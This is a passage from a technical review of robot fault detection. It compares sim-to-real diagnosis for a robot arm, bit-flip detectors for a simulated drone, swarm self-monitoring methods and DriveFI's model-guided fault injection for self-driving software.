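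Mc Court and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the twin leaves out the real arm's noise and sensor imprecision. A healthy simulated arm follows its commands so closely that the small deviations of a healthy real arm look like a fault. More than half of the network's reports of steady-state errors in motors 2 and 4 were wrong, so it probably assigned many of the healthy runs to these two classes.

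Testing the CentraleSupélec network only in simulation would not have revealed the problem, because it did well on simulated data. In *Fault Diagnosis of Industrial Robots Using a Digital Twin*, Ben Hnaien, Gascard and colleagues (2025) simulated an industrial arm and blocked each of its six motors at eight different times, giving 48 fault classes and one healthy class. Their network was 87.35 percent accurate overall and classified the healthy state perfectly, but both the training and the test data came from the simulation.

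The network also confused faults with each other. Motor 1 turns the arm around a vertical axis, so its faults have a distinctive effect on the claw's path. The other three turn around horizontal axes, and a fault in any of them could leave the claw too low. Stuck motors were mostly easier to identify than steady-state errors because they disturb the movement more. The exceptions were motors 3 and 4, which are so close together that the claw may move in much the same way whichever is stuck.

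Averaged over the eight faulty classes alone, the recall is 69 percent, far better than guessing, so the network learned a good deal about real faults from simulated ones. It had not learned how a healthy real arm moves. Recordings of healthy arms are the easiest kind to get, but if they were the only real runs added to the training data, and nearly all the simulated runs were faulty, the network could learn to recognise real sensor noise and classify any real run as healthy.

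### Training a network to ignore the difference

Chen, Fu and Zeng (2025) tried to solve this problem in *A domain adaptation neural network for digital twin-supported fault diagnosis*, with the same 3,600 simulated and 90 real runs. They used domain-adversarial training, which pushes a network to rely on features that look alike in two sets of data, or domains, in this case data from the simulation and from the real arm.

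The network has three parts. A feature extractor condenses each run into a list of numbers, the features. From these, a label predictor works out which of the nine classes the run belongs to, and a domain classifier works out whether the run is simulated or real. The training then works as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes both simulated and real runs.
2. The label predictor classifies the simulated runs, whose classes are known. Training adjusts both the predictor and the extractor to reduce its errors.
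3. The domain classifier tries to tell simulated runs from real ones, and training adjusts it to get better at this.
4. Training adjusts the feature extractor in the opposite direction, to make the domain classifier worse.

The feature extractor is trained to minimise *L*(label) − λ × *L*(domain), where *L*(label) measures the label predictor's errors and *L*(domain) measures the domain classifier's. Because of the minus sign, features that increase the domain classifier's errors lower the total, and λ sets the weight of this effect. A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the domain classifier implements this. It passes the features on unchanged, but multiplies the corrections coming back from the domain classifier by −λ. Chen and colleagues increase λ from 0 to almost 1 during training, so the network can first learn to tell the faults apart.

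Suppose the simulated claw always stops within a tenth of a millimetre of its target when the arm is healthy, while the real one is usually two millimetres off. A feature that measures errors this small would distinguish simulated data from real data, so training discourages it. A feature that responds only to errors of several centimetres would remain, because faults produce errors that large in both the simulated and the real arm.

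This method raised accuracy on the real arm from 70.00 to 80.22 percent. The 70.00 percent is higher than the first study's result because it comes from a different kind of network. Chen and colleagues compared several kinds and got the best results from a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns in the data. They then used a CNN as the feature extractor.

| Network | Simulated validation runs | Real arm |
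|---|---|---|
| LSTM (Mc Court and colleagues) | 92.44% | 61.56% |
| LSTM (Chen and colleagues) | 92.22% | 56.00% |
| CNN (Chen and colleagues) | 96.78% | 70.00% |
| CNN with domain-adversarial training (Chen and colleagues) | 95.28% | 80.22% |

Replacing the LSTM with a CNN therefore improved accuracy by 14 points, more than the 10 points from domain-adversarial training. Some of those 10 points may be due to the network's size rather than the training method. Chen and colleagues describe the CNN in their final model as "deeper and wider", which may mean it was larger than the ordinary CNN.

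The most useful change was in the healthy class, where the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose from 0.07 to 0.67. The network no longer classifies almost every run of the real arm as faulty, but it still labels some healthy runs as faulty, some faulty runs as healthy, or both.

### What the network saw of the real arm

Domain-adversarial training needs data from both domains, so Chen and colleagues gave the network the real runs during training, without their labels. They then tested it on the same 90 runs, so the network had already adapted to the recordings it was tested on. A better test would use new recordings, since a maintenance engineer wants to diagnose faults that happen after training.

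The real runs were also unusually convenient because, like the simulated ones, they contained all nine classes in equal numbers. Unlabelled data from an arm in ordinary use would come almost entirely from healthy runs. *A Comprehensive Review of Digital Twin* (2022) notes that real data may lack some classes in practice, and calls adaptation under these conditions partial domain adaptation. Making the real and simulated features look alike could then do harm, because eight-ninths of the simulated runs are faulty and the network might make healthy real runs resemble them.

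An engineer could avoid this by injecting every fault into the real arm, but would then know the labels and could train on them. When Chen and colleagues trained the networks only on real data, using 70 percent of the runs and testing on the rest, none reached 20 percent accuracy. The natural alternative would be to train a network on the simulated runs together with a few labelled real ones, but they didn't report results for this.

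Chen and colleagues also confirm that the faults in the real arm were injected. Both studies therefore measure the gap between a simulator and a real machine with the same two types of fault, and neither measures the gap between injected faults and those that develop on their own.

### Two industrial arms

The method did not help in a later experiment with larger robots. Petersen, Jawahar and colleagues (2026) built *FactoryNet*, a collection of recordings that includes injected faults in two real industrial arms, a UR3 and a KUKA KR10, and in simulations of both. The simulated faults include heavier loads, failed grippers and collisions. The researchers discarded more than 5,000 simulated faulty runs because the fault left no measurable trace. This avoids the s-bot problem of labelling a run as faulty when its data look normal, but it makes the remaining faults easier to detect than average.

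They trained detectors on simulated runs to distinguish faulty runs from healthy ones, then tested them on the real arms. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty run a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors' AUROCs ranged from 0.44 to 0.58, and none was clearly better than guessing, even when the simulated and real arms were the same model.

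Domain-adversarial training changed the score from 0.546 to 0.548. This is weak evidence against the method, because the training failed to make the simulated and real data look alike, and a classifier could still separate them perfectly. Matching the correlations between features made them almost indistinguishable, but the detector still scored only 0.519. Making the data look alike is therefore not enough if the simulated faults lack the effects that matter in the real machine.

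The choice of signals is one likely reason for the difference from the CentraleSupélec result. When an industrial arm picks up a box that is too heavy, its controller makes the motors work harder to keep the arm on its path, so the fault shows up in the motor current but hardly at all in the movement. A stuck motor can't compensate, so the claw visibly goes to the wrong place.

The researchers then adjusted their simulator to reproduce the UR3's motor current when it lifted a box of 1.2 kilograms instead of 0.6. A detector trained only on the adjusted simulation scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the real current, compared with 0.61 before. But they had used real recordings of this fault to make the adjustment, and the improvement did not carry over to the KUKA arm. If engineers need real examples of each fault to simulate it well enough, simulation can only give them more examples of faults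 they have already recorded.

### Faults that nobody injected

Natural faults can be quite different from the two in the CentraleSupélec study. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 30 incidents in a fleet of 96 robots. Nineteen began with a computing or network fault, such as a computer running out of memory, and nine with a hardware fault in the chassis, joints, battery or sensors.

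Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026), in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring*, tested a monitoring method on natural faults, using recordings of up to three years from 21 robots in a car manufacturer's fleet. Only five of the robots had a confirmed mechanical failure. The method learns the normal pattern of differences between commanded and measured torque in each joint, then tracks how often new readings fall outside it. It uses the five failures only for testing.

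The researchers also tested the method on a mathematical model with artificial wear that increased steadily. The correlation between the method's indicator and time was 0.998, so the indicator rose almost without interruption. On the robots that failed, the correlation was 0.61. For an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal data, it fell from 0.986 to 0.42. Real wear was evidently much harder to follow than artificial wear, although Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues warn that some of their scores are only indicative because so few robots failed. They also don't report how many failures an alarm would have caught or how many false alarms it would have raised. Their method never trains on injected faults, so the results don't show whether a network like the one from CentraleSupélec would recognise a motor that had worn out naturally.

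## Detectors that learn only normal behaviour: a drone and a robot swarm

The detectors for the s-bots and the robot arm learned from injected faults. If a detector learns only normal behaviour, researchers need injected faults only for testing. The test is also more informative, because every fault is new to the detector.

Researchers have tried detectors that learn only normal behaviour on a simulated drone whose computer makes occasional errors, and on swarms of small robots that monitor each other. But in several of these studies, known faults influenced the design, usually when the researchers chose what to measure or where to set a threshold.

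### One flipped bit per flight

*MAVFI* (Hsiao, Wan and colleagues, 2021) injected faults into the software of a simulated drone that had to fly to a destination without hitting anything. The software works in three stages. Perception turns depth-camera images into a three-dimensional map of occupied space and checks for imminent collisions. Planning finds a route through the free space, and control turns the route into flight commands. Each stage consists of one or more programs that send their results to each other, so a wrong number in one program can spread to the next.

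In each test flight, the researchers flipped a single bit, once, while one of the programs was running. Radiation or an unstable supply voltage can flip a bit in a processor this way. The researchers left out faults in memory, which error-correcting codes usually protect, and faults in the processor's control logic. Their fault model also excludes physical faults such as broken rotors and dirty lenses.

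Their first experiment used an environment with few obstacles. For each program, they compared 100 flights with a fault in that program with 100 fault-free flights. Faults in most of the perception software made little difference. If a flipped bit marks one occupied cell of the map as free, the cells around it are still marked as occupied, so the drone still avoids the obstacle. The exception was the collision check, where a wrong result can make the drone change its route unnecessarily or fly into something. Faults in planning and control, which affect the drone's movements directly, lengthened flights by up to 57.3 percent and reduced the success rate by up to 8 percent.

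Hsiao and colleagues conclude that planning and control are more critical than perception, the focus of earlier research. This is convincing for single bit flips, but other perception faults could be much worse. A smeared lens might corrupt thousands of neighbouring cells for the rest of the flight, leaving no correct cells around them to compensate.

### Monitoring 12 bits out of 64

The programs exchange values such as waypoints and speeds as 64-bit floating-point numbers. One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and the other 52, called the mantissa, hold the digits. Flipping the sign bit turns a speed of 2 metres per second into −2, and flipping one of the exponent bits turns it into 512. But for 46 of the 52 mantissa bits, a flip changes the speed by less than 1 percent.

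When the researchers injected faults into these values, flips in the sign and exponent did the most harm. They therefore designed their detectors to monitor only those 12 bits, which also saves computing time. The researchers thus used injected faults to choose what the detectors monitor, although the training data contain none. The detectors can miss errors in the mantissa, where flipping the highest bit turns 2 metres per second into 3.

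The detectors use the change in each value since the previous time step. A drone moves continuously, so these changes are normally small and roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A sudden jump therefore stands out, but a frozen value may not, because a change of zero is normal.

### The Gaussian detector and the autoencoder

The Gaussian detector keeps separate statistics for each value it monitors. When the *k*-th change, *x*ₖ, arrives, it updates a running mean *M* and a running total *S*:

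*M*ₖ = *M*ₖ₋₁ + (*x*ₖ − *M*ₖ₋₁) / *k*

*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + (*x*ₖ − *M*ₖ₋₁)(*x*ₖ − *M*ₖ)

It starts with *M*₁ = *x*₁ and *S*₁ = 0. *S* is the sum of the squared distances from the mean, so the standard deviation is σ = √(*S*ₖ / (*k* − 1)). The detector can calculate the mean and the standard deviation without storing earlier data. For example, if the first three changes are 0, 2 and 1, both are 1.

The detector raises an alarm when a new change is more than *n* standard deviations from the mean, where the engineer chooses *n*. With *n* = 3, the detector in this example would accept a change of 3 but not a change of 5. After an alarm, the software repeats the calculations of the affected stage. A bit flip is transient, so the second result is normally correct. Repeating the calculations would not help against a permanent fault.

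The autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, which here consists of the changes from all three stages together. Its first half has layers of 13, 6 and 3 neurons, so it must compress the input into three numbers. The second half reconstructs the input from these. This is possible only if the values depend on each other in regular ways, as they do when the drone is flying normally. The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the *m* input values *x*ᵢ and the reconstructed values *y*ᵢ:

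*E* = (1/*m*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

An input that doesn't fit the usual pattern is hard to reconstruct, so *E* rises. Hsiao and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest reconstruction error recorded during fault-free operation.

The autoencoder can detect some faults that the Gaussian detector misses. Suppose a flipped bit makes the drone accelerate to the left when the next waypoint is on the right. The acceleration and the waypoint may each be within their normal ranges, so the Gaussian detector raises no alarm, but the autoencoder can detect that the combination is unusual.

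### Flights saved and false alarms

The researchers trained both detectors on fault-free flights in 100 randomly generated environments, then tested them in four other environments. In each of the four, they ran 100 fault-free reference flights and 900 flights with one injected fault each: 300 without a detector, 300 with the Gaussian detector and 300 with the autoencoder. Each group of 300 had 100 faults in each stage. At about five minutes per flight, the 4,000 flights amount to two weeks of simulation. The table shows the share of flights that reached their destination.

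| Environment | No fault | Fault, no detector | Fault, Gaussian detector | Fault, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 100.0% | 91.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Farm | 100.0% | 97.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Sparse | 95.0% | 88.3% | 94.3% | 95.0% |
| Dense | 85.0% | 75.3% | 83.0% | 84.7% |

Hsiao and colleagues report that the Gaussian detector recovered up to 89.6 percent of failures and the autoencoder up to 100 percent. The first figure comes from the Sparse environment, where faults reduced the success rate by 6.7 percentage points and the detector restored 6.0 of them. By the same calculation, the Gaussian detector recovered 84 percent in the Factory, 79 percent in the Dense environment and 74 percent on the Farm. The autoencoder recovered 100 percent on the Farm and in the Sparse environment, 97 percent in the Dense environment and 92 percent in the Factory. A recovery of 100 percent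 means that the drone failed no more often than it did without faults, which was 5 percent of the time in the Sparse environment.

Across all four environments, 1,058 of 1,200 flights succeeded without a detector, 1,126 with the Gaussian detector and 1,137 with the autoencoder. Both detectors clearly helped, but the autoencoder's lead of 11 flights could be due to chance. Its advantage in flight time was larger. In the Dense environment, the slowest successful flight with a fault took 93.3 percent longer than normal. The Gaussian detector reduced this delay to about 35 percent and the autoencoder to about 20 percent, although each of these figures depends on a single flight.

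The Dense environment was the hardest because the drone had to keep turning and braking. This widened the range of its normal movements, so more faults fell within that range. Any detector that learns only normal behaviour has this difficulty when normal behaviour is varied.

The study does not report the share of faults detected or the false alarm rate, but its figures for computing time provide a clue. The Gaussian detector increased computing time by up to 2.22 percent and the autoencoder by up to 0.0062 percent. Most of the difference comes from the work the software does after an alarm. With the Gaussian detector, it may have to update the map (289 milliseconds) or plan a new route (83 milliseconds), while with the autoencoder it repeats only the control stage (0.46 milliseconds).

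In the Sparse environment, the Gaussian detector's repeated calculations took up almost 1 percent of computing time for perception and almost 1 percent for planning. If total computing time is about as long as a flight, which was 115 seconds for this processor in the study, that is roughly four map updates and 13 new routes per flight. Each flight had only one injected fault, so most of these would be responses to false alarms or to repeated alarms for the same fault. The same estimate for the autoencoder is at most one repeated calculation in four flights, so it seems to have raised far fewer false alarms.

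Even with the Gaussian detector, each false alarm adds only a fraction of a second of computing. The usual alternative, installing spare processors and comparing their results, makes the drone heavier and uses more power. Hsiao and colleagues estimate that three redundant processors would make flights take 1.06 times as long on one drone and 1.91 times as long on another, the DJI Spark.

### Robots that look for rare behaviour

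In the s-bot experiments, a leader learned to recognise its follower's faults from labelled recordings. Robots in a larger group can detect faults without labels by treating whatever most of them are doing as normal. Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017) tested this idea in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* with a simulated swarm of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7.5 centimetres across, in an arena three metres square.

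Each robot observes the others within a metre and describes each neighbour by the answers to six yes-or-no questions:

- Does it usually have another robot within 15 centimetres?
- Does it usually have one between 15 and 30 centimetres away?
- Is it moving?
- Does it often change direction as it moves?
- Does it do so when other robots are near?
- Does it do so when none are near?

There are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of answers. The robots exchange their observations, and for each question they accept the majority's answer.

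Each robot then counts how many of its neighbours have each set of answers and uses a mathematical model of the immune system to decide which sets are too rare. In the model, every set stimulates simulated effector cells, which start an immune response, and regulatory cells, which suppress it. Regulatory cells can multiply only where effector cells are also active. If few neighbours share a set, the effector cells come to dominate and the robot classes the behaviour as abnormal. If many do, the regulatory cells dominate and the robot tolerates it.

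The robots vote in ten-second cycles. A robot votes against a neighbour only if it has classed the neighbour's behaviour as abnormal for most of the first nine seconds. The robots exchange votes during the tenth second, and the swarm needs more than five votes on a robot to reach a decision.

This method uses no fault labels, but it depends on human knowledge. O'Keeffe, Tarapore and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* that someone who knows the robots and their tasks has to define the features. Tarapore and colleagues also used trial runs to find how many votes would keep false alarms low.

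To test the method, they injected one of seven permanent faults into one robot of the swarm. Three faults made its four front proximity sensors always report a clear path, always report an obstacle or give random readings. A fourth added large random errors to the sensor that measures the distance and direction of other robots. The other three stopped the left wheel, the right wheel or both. The swarm's task was to gather, spread out, move as a flock, find a beacon or forage. They did 20 ten-minute runs for each combination of fault and task, 700 in total.

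The researchers measured the share of each run during which the swarm identified the faulty robot. In the first four tasks, the average was 89 percent for the wheel faults and for proximity sensors that always reported an obstacle or gave random readings. It was 55 percent for proximity sensors that always reported a clear path and 32 percent for the distance-and-direction sensor. In foraging, the average was 84 percent for the other six faults but 1 percent for the distance-and-direction sensor.

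Most of the missed faults had little or no effect on the robot's behaviour. Robots that are spreading out don't use the distance-and-direction sensor, so a broken one makes no difference. When the swarm gathers, a robot that can't detect obstacles should bump into others, but its neighbours move out of the way, which hides the fault.

When no robot had a fault, the swarm correctly classed its robots as normal between 97 and 99 percent of the time, depending on the task. With 20 robots and a decision about each every ten seconds, an error rate of 2 percent means 24 false alarms in a ten-minute run, though several may concern the same robot. In two of the flocking runs, for instance, up to five healthy robots wandered for between 40 and 120 seconds before they found the flock, and the swarm flagged them as faulty. Tarapore and colleagues argue that these robots really were behaving abnormally,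 which is true, but anyone who tried to repair them would find nothing wrong.

The method's main advantage is that it adapts to changes in the swarm's behaviour. When the whole swarm switched from spreading out to flocking and back, false alarms averaged no more than 1 percent. An s-bot detector would probably have needed new training runs for each task. However, the method is slower. In preliminary experiments, the swarm took an average of 51 seconds to detect a fault, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were a few seconds apart, whereas the s-bots usually took only two or three. Later, in *Fault Detection in a Swarm of Physical Robots*, Tarapore, Timmis and Christensen (2019) found that seven real robots could reliably detect sensor and motor faults in each other in three tasks.

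### What labelled faults add

*A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots* (Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues, 2024) kept the observing and voting but replaced the immune model with classifiers trained on labelled examples of faulty and healthy robots. It used the same simulated robots, the same seven faults and four of the same tasks, so comparing the two studies shows what labels can add.

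One version of their detector used the same six yes-or-no features as the 2017 method and did better than it in 17 of the 28 combinations of fault and task. Another used numbers such as the distance to the nearest neighbour and did better in 20. Part of the gain may come from scoring, because they left out the first 45 seconds of their own runs, when robots in unlucky starting positions can look faulty, and compared the results with the figures published in 2017.

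While the swarm gathered, the numerical version was particularly good at detecting a robot that couldn't sense obstacles. Such a robot gets closer to its neighbours than a healthy one, but the yes-or-no features don't distinguish between a gap of 10 centimetres and a collision. The improvement therefore came from better measurements, which a detector without fault labels could also use.

Labels made no difference when the fault didn't change the robot's behaviour. No method could detect a broken distance-and-direction sensor in a robot that was spreading out, and all did badly at detecting that a flocking robot couldn't sense obstacles.

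The classifiers should have a clear advantage when many robots are faulty, because they don't need a healthy majority for comparison. Carminati and colleagues varied the probability that a robot was faulty from 10 to 90 percent and found that performance stayed about the same in nearly all cases. But this result is hard to interpret because they measured performance with an F-score that gives more weight to detecting faults than to avoiding false alarms. A useless detector that flagged every robot would score about 0.36 if 10 percent of robots were faulty and 0.98 if 90 percent were. The classifiers' ability to distinguish faulty robots from healthy ones could therefore decline while their score stayed constant.

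They don't report a test on a kind of fault missing from the training data. The 2017 method used no training data, so its results are better evidence of how it would handle an unexpected fault.

### Comparing a robot with its simulated self

Millard, Timmis and Winfield, in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used a third definition of normal behaviour. They ran a copy of a real e-puck's control program in a simulator and compared where the real and simulated robots ended up. This method doesn't need a group of robots, so it could work even if every robot in a swarm had the same fault. It also takes account of the reasons for the robot's behaviour. If the program tells the robot to stop, the simulated robot stops too, and there is no alarm.

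The researchers tested the detector with a left wheel that turned too slowly, which made the robot gradually veer left. The simulator predicted straight movement well, but near the arena wall its simplified sensors made the simulated robot turn differently from the real one. The two drifted apart even without a fault, so the researchers had to regularly reset the simulated robot to the real robot's position. Resetting every five seconds left too little time for the slow wheel to have a clear effect, and resetting every 15 seconds allowed too much drift. Resetting every ten seconds gave almost perfect results, with an alarm when the smoothed distance between the real and predicted positions exceeded 57 millimetres.

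Millard and colleagues chose this approach because training a classifier would require knowing every possible fault in advance. Their model of normal behaviour contains no faults, but they used runs that included the slow wheel to choose the threshold that detected the most faults without any false alarms. They note that the best interval for this fault may not suit another. The near-perfect result therefore shows that the method can work, but not how well these settings would detect a different fault.

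### When every robot is wearing out

An injected fault usually makes one healthy robot faulty in an instant, but dust and wear gradually affect all the robots in a swarm. This gradual wear undermines the assumption that most robots are healthy. If they all slowed down at the same rate, none would stand out, except perhaps one that had just been repaired.

O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, studied this problem in a simulated swarm. He represented the condition of each motor and sensor with a number that falls from 1 (perfect) to 0. A swarm of ten foraging robots collected the most when robots went for maintenance at a value between 0.7 and 0.8, so he aimed for detection at 0.75. Below about 0.3, some robots could no longer get back to base.

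His detector also flags behaviour that is common in one robot but rare in its neighbours. In one experiment, one robot's motors wore out while the condition of the other nine robots stayed above 0.75. The detector flagged the worn robot for 67 percent of the time it spent below 0.75, and the median condition at detection was 0.45. O'Keeffe then gave the detector a memory of behaviour it had flagged in earlier runs, so that similar behaviour would trigger an alarm sooner. With the memory, the detector flagged the worn robot for 85 percent of the time it spent below 0.75, and the median condition at detection rose to 0.57. The median false alarm rate remained zero.

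The detector had in effect produced its own fault labels, and such labels can be wrong. When O'Keeffe repeated the process for worn sensors, adding what the improved detector had flagged, false alarms became frequent in some experiments. False alarms also increased for worn motors when six or more of the ten robots were wearing out at once. No one labelled the stored behaviour, but O'Keeffe tuned the detector by hand on recordings in which he knew every robot's condition.

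### The case for and against training without faults

The usual objection to learning only normal behaviour is that the detector can't tell a harmless novelty from a fault. This happened with the robots that were late to join the flock, and failure detectors for learned manipulation policies that train only on successes have the same problem when an unusual attempt succeeds. Fault labels don't solve it by themselves. The robot arm's network was trained with them and still classified every healthy run of the real arm as faulty. Both kinds of detector need recordings that cover the range of normal behaviour, and labels help mainly by showing which differences matter.

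Millard and colleagues assume that a fault is harmless if its effects are too small to distinguish from normal behaviour. This is reasonable for a wheel that is very slightly slow, but not for a dormant fault. A robot with a broken distance-and-direction sensor can spread out as well as any other, but it will get lost as soon as the swarm has to gather. Labels didn't help Carminati and colleagues detect this fault, because there was nothing in the robot's behaviour to learn from. A self-test of the sensor would be more useful. Tarapore and colleagues suggest that each robot could also compare its own measurements with what its neighbours report about it.

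The choice should therefore depend mostly on the consequences of a false alarm. For the drone, a false alarm wastes only a fraction of a second of computing, so it makes sense to react to anything unusual. If an alarm means excluding a robot from the swarm or sending someone to inspect it, a detector trained on labelled faults is probably the better choice for the faults engineers expect. They could still use a detector of unusual behaviour, with a higher threshold, for other faults.

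A detector trained only on normal behaviour also can't identify the broken part. O'Keeffe and colleagues identify it by putting a suspect robot through a series of diagnostic tests. The swarm stores the behaviour that accompanied each diagnosed fault and can recognise the same fault more quickly the next time. The labelled examples come from faults that occur while the robots are working, so nobody has to predict them, but each fault has to occur once before the swarm can learn to recognise it.

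## DriveFI: choosing which faults to inject into a self-driving system

Most of the bit flips that Hsiao and colleagues injected into their simulated drone did no visible harm. Self-driving cars can tolerate even more faults, so an engineer who injects them at random may run thousands of simulations without seeing a fault that endangers anybody, and learn little about the rare faults that cause crashes.

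Jha, Banerjee and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Nvidia built DriveFI to find dangerous faults without simulating all the harmless ones (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). DriveFI uses a statistical model of the driving software to predict which faults would leave the car unable to stop in time, then injects only those. The researchers applied it in simulation to two driving systems, Nvidia's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo.

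They had already built two simpler tools. In *AVFI*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) corrupted a simulated car's camera images, commands, message timing and neural network, and counted traffic violations per kilometre. They also measured the time from injection to the first violation, which is the time available for a fault detector to prevent it. In their preliminary results, violations increased significantly when commands reached the car late (a delay of 30 frames was only two seconds).

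In *Kayotee*, Jha, Tsai and colleagues (2019) used the second tool to trace the effects of a flipped bit in a graphics processor (GPU) through Nvidia's driving software to the car's movements and the surrounding traffic. The control loop never runs exactly the same way twice, so they compared each faulty run with the range of values from several fault-free runs. They published the method but no numerical results, because the driving system is proprietary.

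### Why most faults disappear

Engineers call a fault masked when its effects die out before they affect the system's behaviour. Jha and colleagues give three reasons why masking happens so often in self-driving cars.

One is rapid recomputation. A production system recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a new command replaces a wrong one after about a hundredth of a second. A heavy car hardly changes speed in that time.

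The software also filters its sensor data by combining each new reading with a prediction from earlier ones, so a single absurd reading shifts an obstacle's estimated position only a little. Another program, the PID controller, prevents sudden changes in the throttle, brakes and steering.

The last reason is that many scenes leave the car room for error. If the road ahead is empty, for example, a car that briefly accelerates by mistake won't hit anything.

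To measure masking, Jha and colleagues flipped randomly chosen bits in the GPU running DriveAV during 2,400 simulations of three freeway scenarios. Of these faults, 1.9 percent changed the commands sent to the car, and none of those led to a dangerous situation. Another 7.35 percent made the software crash or hang. The researchers expect a backup system to take over in such cases, so the absence of hazards depends partly on that backup working.

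Even a longer fault can be harmless if the car has time to recover. In one DriveAV run, the researchers corrupted the throttle command in 30 consecutive scenes. A scene corresponds to one camera frame, and the simulated car received 7.5 frames a second, so the fault lasted four seconds. The car sped up, then braked harder than in the fault-free run until it had made up for the extra speed. In an Apollo run, a throttle fault of the same length began too late for the car to stop safely.

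### How much room the car has

DriveFI measures the room to spare with a quantity called the safety potential:

δ = *d*(safe) − *d*(stop)

Here, *d*(safe) is the maximum distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*(stop) is the distance it needs to stop with the strongest comfortable braking. The researchers calculate δ separately for the direction of travel and for sideways movement. They treat the edges of the lane as obstacles, so drifting out of the lane also reduces the safety potential. The car is in a safe state when δ is positive in both directions.

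In the paper's main example, a car is driving on a freeway at 33.5 metres per second when another car moves into its lane, reducing the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. At that moment, DriveFI changes the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6. The car accelerates, its safety potential becomes negative, and it crashes despite braking.

A rough calculation shows why the timing of the fault matters. On a straight road, a car with speed *v* and braking deceleration *a* needs *v*² / (2*a*) to stop. If *a* is 5 metres per second squared, the car in the example needs 112 metres. Increasing its speed by just 0.3 metres per second adds 2 metres, which uses up the whole safety potential. Before the other car changed lanes, using it up would have taken an increase of almost 3 metres per second, so the same throttle fault a few seconds earlier might have had no consequences.

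### Predicting the next scene

To find such moments, DriveFI predicts what each fault would do using a Bayesian network. This is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. The arrows follow the flow of data through the driving software. What the car perceives affects its planned commands, which affect the smoothed commands, which affect the car's speed and position in the next scene.

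The researchers assumed that each variable follows a bell curve whose mean is a weighted sum of the variables that feed into it. They estimated the weights from simulations with and without random faults. They needed the runs with faults because some variables hardly change in normal driving.

DriveFI then tests each candidate fault as follows:

1. It runs the driving scenario once without faults and records the variables in every scene.
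2. For one scene, it sets the chosen variable to the faulty value and keeps the recorded values of all variables that the fault can't affect.
3. It calculates the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next scene.
4. From these, it calculates the new stopping distance and safety potential.
5. If the safety potential was positive without the fault and is zero or negative with it, the fault counts as critical.

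In the second step, DriveFI also cuts the arrows leading into the faulty variable. A high throttle value is normally evidence that the road ahead is clear, since the software would not otherwise accelerate, but an injected value is not. If the arrows were left in place, the network could infer that a dangerous situation was safe.

The calculation covers only the next scene, so it may miss faults that take longer to become dangerous. It can also select harmless faults, because a negative safety potential means that comfortable braking isn't enough, but harder braking might still prevent a collision. The researchers therefore simulated every selected fault to see what happened.

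### 561 selected faults

The main DriveFI experiment used Apollo in three urban scenarios of 2,400 scenes each. Each of the 41 fault types sets one output of a software module to a particular wrong value for a single scene. For example, a fault can apply the brakes fully, double the measured speed or make an obstacle disappear.

With 41 fault types and 2,400 scenes, there are 98,400 possible faults in each scenario. At nine minutes per simulation, testing them all would take 615 days. DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours. In the simulator, 460 of these (82 percent) caused a hazard, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle in its path or strayed more than 0.8 metres from the centre of the lane. The researchers also ran each scenario 50 times without a fault, and no hazards occurred.

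The paper's introduction compares the 561 faults with the 98,400 candidates, but the 561 come from all three scenarios, which together have 295,200 candidates. Its claim that DriveFI is 3,690 times faster than testing everything also compares one scenario (615 days) with all three (four hours), and it leaves out the 54 hours needed to simulate the selected faults. With both corrections, DriveFI is about 760 times faster, not counting the simulations used to train the network.

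The 561 selected faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 scenes. None were in the scenario where all the other vehicles stayed in another lane. In the other two scenarios, the critical moments included when the car had just noticed a pedestrian or just started to brake. Turns were also critical if there was no vehicle ahead to follow, because the car then depended on seeing the lane markings.

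Scenes in which a single fault is dangerous are also useful for testing the system's design, because some may be dangerous even when nothing is broken. Jha and colleagues compare their throttle example with a fatal Tesla crash in which the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing another in front of it. Tesla's Autopilot had accelerated and recognised the second vehicle too late. The cause was a design problem, but a fault that delayed recognition could have had the same result.

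The selected faults also show which module outputs need the most protection. The throttle value accounted for 24 percent of them, an input to the PID controller for 18 percent, and the type of obstacle identified from the combined sensor data for 15 percent. DriveFI never selected 56 percent of the fault types. One of these was misclassification by the camera alone, probably because the other sensors can compensate for it.

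A ranking based on how often faults disturb the car is quite different. In campaigns with randomly timed faults, steering errors in Apollo took the car outside its normal range of distances in 46 percent of runs, while throttle errors did so in only 7 percent. But steering errors that made the car leave its lane were only 1.4 percent of the critical faults. An engineer who protected the outputs that most often disturb the car could neglect an output that rarely disturbs it but can cause a collision.

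### What the random injections were

Jha and colleagues also report that 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no hazards. DriveFI's campaign injected different faults, so comparing the two campaigns does not directly test random selection against DriveFI.

If the researchers had drawn the 5,000 faults uniformly at random from the same candidates, they should have found about 8 hazards (5,000 × 460 / 295,200). Using the introduction's incorrect total of 98,400 candidates, the expected number would be about 23. The expected number could be higher than 8, because DriveFI may have missed some hazards and nobody simulated the remaining candidates. If it is 8, the chance of finding none is less than one in 2,000.

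This is because at least 2,400 of the 5,000 faults were the bit flips in the GPU running DriveAV. These differed from the selected faults in almost every respect, including the driving software, the roads and the kind of fault. A random bit flip usually changes nothing important, whereas each selected fault replaced an important value with a wrong one.

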